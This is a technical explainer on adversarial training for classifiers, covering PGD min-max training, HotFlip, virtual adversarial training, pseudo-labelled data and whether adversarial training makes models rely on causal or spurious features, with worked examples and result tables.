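Adversarial training adds the altered inputs to the training data with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on each clean image and its altered copy equally, and made new copies as the network changed. Error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, compared with 86.2% after training with random changes of the same size. Error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

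Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change to each input that most increases the loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss after the attack. If that loss is close to zero for some input, no allowed change to the input will make the model misclassify it.

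Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. For an ℓ∞ limit, the method works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Take a small step in the direction of the sign of the gradient, to increase the loss.
3. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
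4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

The network then trains on the result with the original label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and limited the total change in each pixel value to 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with a value of 100 could therefore end up between 92 and 108.

Taking several steps matters because the gradient changes along the way. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against single large steps, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of alterations and had no resistance to projected gradient descent, which takes several steps. To check whether this longer attack was missing much worse alterations, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that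 other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

The best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images after a 20-step attack, which is its robust accuracy. With ordinary training, the same design classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, so training against attacks lowered accuracy on clean images. On handwritten digits, robust accuracy was 89.3% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks that were too small sometimes gave every image the same label when trained against the strong attack.

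Any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, because a better attack might find mistakes that the first one missed.

### When the true label changes too

Adversarial training assumes that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, and nobody checks each altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the procedure to requesting labels for new points, except that a rule copies the label of a nearby point instead of a human providing one.

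The rule is safe when the classes are far apart compared with ε. In the earlier post office example, letters over 100 grams cost more to send. Adding 2 grams to a 50-gram letter doesn't change its price, but adding 2 grams to a 99-gram letter does. Training on the resulting 101-gram letter with its old price would teach the model the wrong price.

For images, the assumption that changed inputs keep their labels fails when the limit on the changes is large enough. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image into the same grey square. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy with a limit of 0.7, but this only shows that its attack was weak, because no classifier can recognise a digit in a grey square.

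Text is harder because it has no equivalent of a barely visible change. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes one word but reverses the meaning. The model should then change its prediction, and adversarial training with the old label would penalize it for doing so.

### Choosing characters and words by gradient

Text also has no small steps. A letter can become another letter, but it can't move 1% of the way there. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, dealt with this by representing each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that character. Replacing a with b moves the 1, and the gradient gives an estimate of how much the loss J will rise:

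∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

If this gradient is 0.5 for "P" and −0.2 for "d" at the end of "mood", changing the word to "mooP" should raise the loss by about 0.7. One forward and one backward pass through the network give estimates for every possible swap at every position, whereas testing the swaps individually would take a forward pass for each. To combine several swaps, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and adds another swap to each.

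Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. They allowed a character swap only if the result was not a known word, which makes the swap less likely to change the meaning. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's 100th birthday changed the prediction from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. On average, the attack needed to change about 4% of the characters. People's median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.5% on clean stories to 85.7% on altered ones.

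The next table shows the effect of adding different kinds of altered text to the training data.

| Added to training | Error on clean text | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Adversarial noise in the characters' numerical representations | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip swaps gave the best results on both measures, but more than two thirds of attacks still succeeded. One reason is that the training used a faster, weaker version of the attack, which computed a single gradient and then made all its swaps at once.

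Swapping whole words needed stricter rules. A replacement had to be close in meaning by a numerical measure and be the same part of speech, and common function words could not be replaced. These rules blocked most harmful swaps, but also most useful ones. On a set of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 successful attacks with one or two swaps, from about 2% of the correctly classified reviews. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a negative review made the classifier mislabel it. The reviewer's opinion of the film had not changed, so the altered review is a usable training example.

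### Perturbation without labels

Adversarial training needs the correct label of every input it perturbs, so it can't use unlabelled inputs. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaced the correct label with the model's own prediction. For each input, their method finds the small change r that alters the prediction most, then trains the model to give the altered input the same prediction as the original:

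loss on labelled examples + α × average of D[p(y | x), p(y | x + r)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The average covers both labelled and unlabelled inputs. The method holds p(y | x) fixed during each update, so these probabilities act as a soft pseudo-label.

In virtual adversarial training, the model can learn from its own soft label because, as in FixMatch, the label and the prediction come from different versions of the input. FixMatch uses distortions known to leave the object recognisable, whereas virtual adversarial training relies only on the limit on the size of r to keep the correct label from changing.

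The divergence is at its minimum of zero when r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction for r. Miyato and colleagues therefore move a tiny distance in a random direction, calculate the gradient at that point, and rescale it to length ε to get r. Repeating this would give a more accurate direction, but doing it once was enough in their experiments.

With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, virtual adversarial training had an error of 14.9%, compared with 18.6% for changes of the same size in random directions. A larger network reduced the error to 14.2%, and adding entropy minimisation reduced it to 13.2%. The two methods work well together because entropy minimisation makes predictions confident, while virtual adversarial training keeps them constant around each input. Both push the decision boundary away from dense groups of inputs, but they can also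 reinforce a confident mistake.

### Why resistance takes more data

In 2018, the best adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on almost all their training images but fewer than half of new ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to explain this gap. The model has two classes, each a bell curve in d dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of zero.

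Suppose each of 10,000 features averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 6. A linear classifier uses as its weights the average of yx, the label (1 or −1) times the input, over its training examples. If it is trained on only one example, each weight is the correct value of 1 plus noise of about 6. These errors mostly cancel when the weighted features are added up. On a new input, the score averages 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier is right 99.7% of the time.

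An attacker can make the errors add up instead. Changing every feature by 0.25 shifts the score by 0.25 × Σ|wᵢ|, or about 12,100, which is enough to reverse most predictions and leaves robust accuracy at about 28%. With ten training examples, the weights are less noisy. The same attack then shifts the score by only about 4,300, and the classifier withstands it nearly every time.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in this model, one example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d to reach high robust accuracy. This result depends on the kind of data. If every feature is either 1 or −1, as pixels nearly are in images of black and white digits, a classifier can undo any small change by rounding each feature before using it, and far fewer examples are then enough.

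### Adding pseudo-labelled images

In the 10,000-feature example, the classifier trained on one labelled input labels new inputs with 99.7% accuracy. Ten of these pseudo-labelled inputs are nearly as useful as ten labelled by hand. Two groups proved versions of this in 2019 and tested it on images.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, explain the idea by splitting the error under attack:

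error under attack ≤ ordinary error + chance that an allowed change alters the prediction

The second term doesn't involve the true label, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate and reduce it. It is also larger in practice. Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified about 13% of clean images and 54% of attacked ones.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and used it to label 500,000 others. They then trained a second network on both sets with an adversarial loss. A classifier had selected the extra images from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from, picking those most likely to belong to the ten classes. The table compares the result with TRADES, the adversarial training method they built on.

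| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training with pseudo-labelled images added | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training with the same images | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row shows that pseudo-labels alone gave no protection. The benefit came from perturbing the new images as well as labelling them.

Carmon and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with true labels on photographs of house numbers. Robust accuracy rose from 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images to 86.0% when they added 531,000 pseudo-labelled images. Giving the added images their true labels raised it only to 86.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the added images themselves.

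Uesato and colleagues got a similar result with far fewer labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and giving those images their true labels would have raised it to 55.5%. Even when the network that supplied the pseudo-labels was wrong on 48% of images, the final network beat adversarial training on the labelled images alone by 6.3 points. Training on a wrongly labelled image can still make a network keep its predictions constant under small changes.

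The choice of images mattered more. Uesato and colleagues added images from the same large collection as Carmon and colleagues, and tested the networks with a stronger attack, under which TRADES scored 52.6%. A network of the same size scored 53.4% with 200,000 added images but only 49.0% with 500,000. They attribute the drop to more images from outside the ten classes. Their best result, 56.3%, used a much deeper network, so the unlabelled images don't explain all of the improvement. Carmon and colleagues benefited from 500,000 images, perhaps because they had trained the classifier that selected their images to recognise irrelevant ones.

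### Robust accuracy by 2026

Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%, under the same limit of 8 that Mądry and colleagues used. This is a large improvement on 45.8%, especially because AutoAttack is a harder test. But small changes still fool the network on nearly a fifth of all images, in addition to the 6.4% it gets wrong without them.

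Mean robust accuracy was much lower, at 53.4% across 98 networks tested on CIFAR-10 with this limit. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it was 46.7% with a limit half as large.

Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 network was 5.9 points below the best ordinary one. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes an addition to existing training methods, also reports lower clean accuracy and describes it as a common trade-off.

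### Perturbing inputs to improve clean accuracy

People train models on perturbed inputs to make them resist attacks or perform better on ordinary new data. The two aims can coincide, as they did for Goodfellow and colleagues' digits and for HotFlip, but they usually conflict on larger image collections. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) aimed only to improve performance on ordinary data. When they trained a medium-sized network entirely on adversarial images from ImageNet, its accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 81.7% to 78.2%.

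Xie and colleagues suspected that the problem was batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by subtracting its average over a batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones. In an evenly mixed batch the average is 1, which is wrong for both kinds. AdvProp keeps separate averages and standard deviations for clean and adversarial images, but uses nearly all the network's other parameters for both. At test time, the network uses only the clean-image values.

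AdvProp raised a large network's accuracy on ImageNet from 84.5% to 85.2%. Accuracy rose more on unusual images, by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult natural photographs, and by 4.8 points on images with altered textures. Larger networks gained more on ordinary ImageNet images, with increases of at least 0.6 points above a certain size and at most 0.4 below it. Making an adversarial copy of each image takes several extra passes through the network, which adds a lot of computation to training, so *Fast AdvProp* (2022) presents a version that needs less.

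AdvProp's adversarial images stay very close to the originals. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, wanted larger changes, to imitate data from places where nobody had yet collected any. A self-driving car trained in one city, for instance, may have to work in another city or in different weather. Starting from a labelled image x₀, their method looks for an image x that maximises

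loss(x, y) − (γ/2) × ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖²

where g(x) is the network's representation of the image just before its final layer. The penalty applies to this representation instead of the pixels, so an image can change colour completely at little cost if the network represents it in much the same way. The method trains the network for a while, adds an altered copy of each image with its original label, and repeats this several times.

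Volpi and colleagues report better performance on digits from unfamiliar sources and on street scenes in different seasons and weather. The assumption that an altered image keeps its label is harder to justify here than for tiny changes. To a first approximation, the method moves an image's representation by 1/γ times the gradient of the loss, away from its own class and towards the others. If γ is too small, the altered image may no longer match its label.

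The right γ also depends on how different the new data will be, which nobody knows during training. Volpi and colleagues therefore train several networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, use the one with the most confident prediction. This is risky because a network can be very confident about an unfamiliar image and still be wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits showed.

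## Whether adversarial training makes models rely on causes

Adversarial training discourages a model from using any feature that a small change to the input can reverse. If those features are mostly spurious, adversarial training should push the model towards core features, and several research groups have argued that it does. Others have found that adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds than ordinary networks do. Both can be right, because the patterns that a small attack exploits often differ from the shortcuts that fail in a new setting.

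### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are easy to fool because ordinary datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but are easy to reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if

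average of y f(x) > 0

and robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed change δ to every input:

average of [min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an attack can remove or reverse its average correlation with the label. Suppose the average of y f(x), the label times the feature's value, is 0.8 for a bird's outline and 0.6 for a faint texture, and an attack can move the outline feature by 0.3 and the texture feature by 1. Under attack, the averages fall to 0.5 and −0.4, so only the texture is non-robust. Ordinary training uses both features because both predict the label, while adversarial training penalises a network for using the texture.

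To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images with apparently wrong labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pairs in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

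They chose the target class in two ways. With random targets, the visible features carry almost no information about the assigned label. With fixed targets, each class is given a different class's label, so every dog is labelled "cat", for example. The visible features then predict the assigned label, but a network that learned only those features would call real dogs cats. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

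| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is more convincing than the one for random targets. With random targets, the alterations might add a little visible evidence for the target class, and Goh found in a reply that this could account for a small amount of accuracy. With fixed targets, relying on the visible features would give the wrong answer, so the network must have got its correct answers from something else.

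A companion experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. A network trained on the altered images without adversarial training was accurate on the original test images and withstood attacks fairly well. When they instead built the images using the representation of an ordinary network, one trained without adversarial training, a network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no resistance to attacks. A network's weakness to attack therefore depends on its training data as well as its training method.

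*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, concludes from such results that non-robust features are useful for predicting the labels of natural images and are not just noise in one training set. But the results don't show whether these features are core or spurious. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so a correlation specific to that source would have helped just as much as a stable one. For example, a fine pattern in a cat's fur and a faint pattern left by the camera could both help predict the label.

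Non-robust features may also not explain every successful attack. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, so a small change to the input can interfere with many of them at once. In small artificial models, adversarial training reduced this overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the two explanations. It used models whose non-robust features were known, and adversarial training removed exactly those features, even where an ordinary model had room to keep every feature. This supports the idea that adversarial training targets non-robust features, but the experiment did not test whether those features were spurious.

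### Content, style and CausalAdv

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, do call them spurious. They divide the causes of an image X into content C, which determines the label Y, and style S, which covers everything else:

S → X ← C → Y

An attacker then adds a perturbation that depends on the image, the label and the network's parameters. Zhang and colleagues assume that the perturbation doesn't change the content, since people still see the same object. They conclude that relying on a correlation between style and label makes networks vulnerable.

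In this graph, style and content are independent overall but become correlated once the image is known, as test and interview scores did among the applicants who passed in the earlier example. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack exploits this kind of correlation by changing it from what it is in natural images.

Their method adds a second classifier to adversarial training. The main classifier predicts the label from a network's internal representation. The second one predicts it from the parts of the same representation that the main classifier doesn't use, which stand for style, with an adjustment for random variation in style. In its simplest form, the loss is

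main loss on attacked images + λ × (style loss on attacked images + β × style loss on clean images)

With λ = 0, this is the method of Mądry and colleagues. Another version extends TRADES in the same way. The table compares each version with the method it extends, using a standard network and a 20-step attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
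|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 83.6% | 51.9% | 56.0% | 25.2% |
| With CausalAdv | 80.4% | 54.4% | 54.1% | 27.6% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 27.9% |
| With CausalAdv | 81.2% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 28.6% |

These figures come from the best point in each training run. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack had fallen to 46.4% with the Mądry method but only to 51.8% with CausalAdv, so CausalAdv also reduced overfitting. On a larger network tested against AutoAttack, the stronger combination of attacks, CausalAdv raised accuracy from 49.6% to 51.6% when combined with the Mądry method and from 52.5% to 54.1% when combined with TRADES.

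The gains are fairly consistent, but they don't show that the network relies more on content. The added loss trains the style classifier to predict the correct label on both attacked and clean images, which could make style a more dependable cue instead of removing it. Zhang and colleagues' graph also leaves out the usual kind of shortcut, because style alone carries no information about the label in it. In Waterbirds, the background alone predicts the label, and representing this would require a link between S and Y like the one between hospital and diagnosis in the patient notes.

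### Instrumental variables

Another group of methods tries to remove spurious correlations without observing what produces them. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) introduces the idea with a study by economist David Card. Education may raise earnings, but ability and family background can affect both, so comparing people with different amounts of education doesn't isolate its effect. Living near a college affects how much education people get but has no obvious direct effect on earnings, so Card could use it as an instrumental variable. This is a source of variation in the cause that is unrelated to the hidden factors and affects the outcome only through that cause.

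With an input X, an outcome Y, a hidden factor U and an instrument R, the graph is

R → X → Y, with X ← U → Y

For example, suppose x = u + r and y = 2x + 3u. If only u varies, y rises by 5 for each unit increase in x. Holding u at 1 and raising r from 0 to 1 instead increases x from 1 to 2 and y from 5 to 7. That is an increase of 2 in y per unit of x, which is the correct effect of x on y.

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, apply this to images. They give the example of a network that recognises the digit 1 by counting vertical edges, so an attacker can fool it by adding a few faint edges. Their instrument is a mask that imitates the eye, showing more detail near a chosen centre than towards the edges. They assume that evidence from causal features grows in proportion to the share α of the image that the mask reveals, while a hidden pattern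 contributes a fixed amount b:

output = αa + b

For each pair of masks, the method penalises

|α₂ × output₁ − α₁ × output₂| = |α₂ − α₁| × |b|

If a = 10, b = 2 and the masks reveal 80% and 40% of the image, the outputs are 10 and 6. The penalty is |0.4 × 10 − 0.8 × 6| = 0.8. With b = 0, the outputs are 8 and 4, and the penalty is zero.

The table compares this method with adversarial training that uses a ten-step attack. "Attacked" means AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

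| Dataset | | Adversarial training | Masks and penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 83.9% | 86.9% | 81.4% |
| | Attacked | 43.2% | 43.2% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 56.5% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| | Attacked | 20.0% | 23.1% | 32.0% |
| mini-ImageNet | Clean | 49.8% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| | Attacked | 13.5% | 8.7% | 19.3% |

Combining the two gave 6 to 12 points more accuracy under attack than adversarial training alone. But the causal penalty accounts for only part of the gain. On CIFAR-100, training on masked images without the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 18.3%, and adding the penalty raised it to 23.1%.

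Tang and colleagues also made a dataset in which geometric shapes determined the label and coloured blocks were correlated with it. Attacks on an ordinary network mainly changed the blocks, while attacks on a network trained with their method had to change the shapes. This is more direct evidence of what the network used, but it covers only one artificial shortcut made of small local patches. The penalty might not apply to a lake that fills the background, because revealing more of the image also reveals more of the lake. The lake's contribution would then grow with α, as the method assumes a causal feature's contribution does.

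Kim and colleagues use the attack as the instrument, taking the difference between a network's internal features for an adversarial image and for the original. One auxiliary network is trained to find features in the adversarial image that still lead to the correct label, while another is trained to find variations that make the first network's task as hard as possible. They call the features that the first network finds causal. They convert these features into a small change to the original image, then add a penalty to adversarial training that brings predictions on attacked images closer to the predictions the causal features give.

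Adding the penalty to five existing defences, each with three kinds of network and three datasets, raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 45 comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. Clean accuracy fell in 32 of them. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 with the Mądry method, accuracy under attack rose from 43.0% to 46.2%.

The improvement is consistent, but the feature difference is doubtful as an instrument. It is unlikely to be independent of the hidden factors, because an attack depends on the image, its label and whatever patterns the network uses. Kim and colleagues also argue that the difference has no direct effect on the outcome, because the later layers of the network classified 0% of images correctly from the difference alone. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on the datasets with ten classes, so a score of 0% means that the difference reliably points away from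 the correct label and therefore carries information about it.

In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) attribute adversarial vulnerability to backgrounds, colours and camera angles. They use random noise in a network's internal features as an instrumental variable. On handwritten digits, their method reached 53.7% accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 41.8% for the method they extended and 69.8% for adversarial training. A test with small perturbations can't show whether a network has stopped relying on backgrounds, because these perturbations leave backgrounds almost unchanged.

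### Why an attack can reward a spurious feature

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training can instead make models rely more on spurious features. They study a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X using weights θ. Y depends only on the core features and random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information about Y once the core features are known.

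If an attacker can change the features by up to ε in the ℓp norm, the worst squared error on an example is

(|Y − θ·X| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can always push the prediction further in the direction of the existing error, and the largest possible push is ε times this second norm of the weights. If the features and noise follow bell curves, averaging over examples gives

adversarial loss = σ² + 2√(2/π) × εσ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖²_q

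where σ² is the average squared error without an attack. Ordinary training minimises only the first term. Adversarial training also reduces the norm of the weights, and it may do this by giving some weight to spurious features.

The simplest case has one core feature and one spurious feature that is an exact copy of it. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then make identical predictions, but their norms can differ.

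| Attack | What ‖θ‖_q measures | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | Sum of the weights' sizes | 1 | 1 |

An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker has a total budget, so if a model uses both features, the attacker must divide the budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so dividing the weight between the features gives no protection. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of 1/3 on it contributes as much to the prediction as a weight of 1 on the core feature. Moving all the weight to the spurious feature then reduces the ℓ∞ penalty from 1 to 0.33.

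Adversarial training can favor using a spurious feature even if it is an imperfect copy of the core feature. Suppose both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and an ℓ2 attacker has ε = 0.5. The adversarial loss is 0.34 with the core feature alone and 0.32 with equal weights on both features, so adversarial training favors equal weights, although they raise the ordinary squared error from 0.01 to 0.06. If the correlation later becomes −0.9, the squared error is 0.96 with equal weights and still 0.01 with the core feature alone.

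In simulations with two core and three spurious features, stronger ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks led to more weight on the spurious ones. Under a strong enough ℓ1 attack, the weights on all features become nearly equal. The spurious features' share of the total squared weight then approaches 60%, because three of the five features are spurious.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, such as a bird and its background. An object's colour can be spurious too, but it occupies the same pixels as the object. The theory also describes the ideal solution given unlimited data, which a network trained on a finite dataset may not reach.

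### Twenty networks and their backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained image networks with ordinary ones. The 20 networks came in two sizes. Other researchers had trained them on ImageNet, ten against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows the results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Test | Trained against ℓ2 attacks | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
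|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions and settings | Larger loss of accuracy, relative to ImageNet | Larger loss of accuracy, relative to ImageNet |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object or its background | Relatively less sensitive to the object | Relatively less sensitive to the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on core or other regions | Relatively less sensitive to core regions | No such pattern |
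| ImageNet-9 | Background from a random class instead of the object's own class | Larger drop in 9 of 10 networks | Larger drop in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Background that doesn't match the bird | Larger drop in 10 of 10 | Larger drop in 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, the background change reduced the larger ordinary network's accuracy by 9.7%, relative to its accuracy on images whose new backgrounds came from the right class. It reduced the accuracy of the same design trained against the strongest ℓ2 attack by 18.9%. The drops generally grew with the size of the attack used in training.

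Adversarially trained networks are less accurate even on ImageNet, which complicates the comparison. The larger ordinary network got 75.8% of ImageNet test images right, and the version trained against the strongest ℓ2 attack got 56.1%. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also tested the networks on images with blur, noise and similar damage, which affects objects and backgrounds equally. Accuracy on these images was a roughly constant fraction of ImageNet accuracy across the networks. On ObjectNet, that fraction was lower for the adversarially trained networks. This suggests that changed backgrounds were a particular problem for them, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects.

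For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept the networks' features fixed and trained only a final layer on the bird photographs, without attacks. The result therefore shows the effect of reusing features from adversarial training on ImageNet, not the effect of adversarial training on Waterbirds itself. The reused features may distinguish birds less well, which could make the final layer rely more on the background.

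Another experiment showed that a spurious feature can protect a network against attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint predicted which half of the classes an image belonged to. They trained networks in the ordinary way and tested them on images with the same correlation. Networks trained with a more predictive tint were more accurate, and their advantage was up to four times larger under attack than on clean images. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An attack within that limit can hardly reverse the tint, even though the tint would be an unreliable predictor on images without the correlation.

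### When perturbation reduces spurious reliance

Results for ℓ∞ attacks are mixed, and Wang, Pan and Wang (January 2026) looked for the conditions in which such attacks help in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. In their setup, each example has a label of 1 or −1, a core feature that follows the label, and a spurious feature that agrees with the label with probability ζ. Each feature forms two bell curves, centred on μ and −μ. Its separability m is μ² when the curves have variance 1, so a larger m means the feature is easier to classify.

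Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change whenever the classifier does. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean examples.
2. Use that classifier to perturb every training example once, towards the wrong label.
3. Train a second linear classifier on the perturbed examples with their original labels.
4. Compare the two classifiers on clean test data where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

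They then derive the best classifier for the perturbed data. Its reliance on the spurious feature depends on a number c that satisfies

c = tanh(½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − φ(c))

The first term inside the brackets grows with the strength of the spurious correlation. The function φ depends on the two separabilities and on the size and direction of the perturbation. Without a perturbation,

φ(c) = m₁m₂c/(m₁ + c²m₂)

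where m₁ is for the core feature and m₂ for the spurious one. If both are 1 and ζ = 0.95, the solution is c = 0.76. The classifier is right on 92% of examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and 58% of the others, or 75% of a balanced test set. Using the core feature alone would give 84%.

Comparing averages gives a rough idea of what the perturbation does. Among training examples with label 1, the core feature averages μ₁ and the spurious feature averages (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because some of its values have the wrong sign. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 lowers both averages by 0.1, so the feature with the smaller average loses a larger fraction of it.

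| ζ | Separability, core and spurious | Core average | Spurious average | Feature weakened more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 and 1 | 1 → 0.9 | 0.4 → 0.3 | Spurious |
| 0.95 | 4 and 1 | 2 → 1.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 | Spurious |
| 0.95 | 1 and 4 | 1 → 0.9 | 1.8 → 1.7 | Core |

This matches what Wang and colleagues found. Perturbing the data with an ℓ∞ attack could improve accuracy on the balanced test when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. It reduced accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate.

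An ℓ2 attack changes each feature in proportion to the classifier's weight on it, so the feature the classifier uses most changes most. In the first row of the table, an ℓ2 attack with a comparable budget would lower the core average from 1 to about 0.86 but the spurious average only from 0.4 to about 0.37. The second classifier would then rely more on the spurious feature relative to the core one. Wang and colleagues likewise found no consistent region in which ℓ2 perturbations helped.

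The experiments used two-dimensional synthetic data and linear classifiers. Training with a new perturbation at every step produced similar patterns to the two-stage proxy, which makes the proxy more credible in that setting. The theory doesn't cover repeated perturbations, though. Nobody knows how to measure the separability of core and spurious features in a collection of photographs, so a user can't check in advance which row of the table applies.

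The analysis may still explain part of the earlier evidence. Half of the ℓ∞-trained networks on ImageNet-9, and four in ten on Waterbirds, did not have larger background drops than ordinary networks. Moayeri and colleagues also found that ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on spurious features in some cases, which their theory could not explain.

### Hard to change is not the same as causal

A feature can be core or not, regardless of whether a small attack can reverse it. A classifier of waterbirds and landbirds could use features of all four kinds.

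| | A small attack can reverse it | A small attack can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Fine detail in the feathers | The shape of the bill |
| Spurious | A faint pattern left by one camera | Water or forest in the background |

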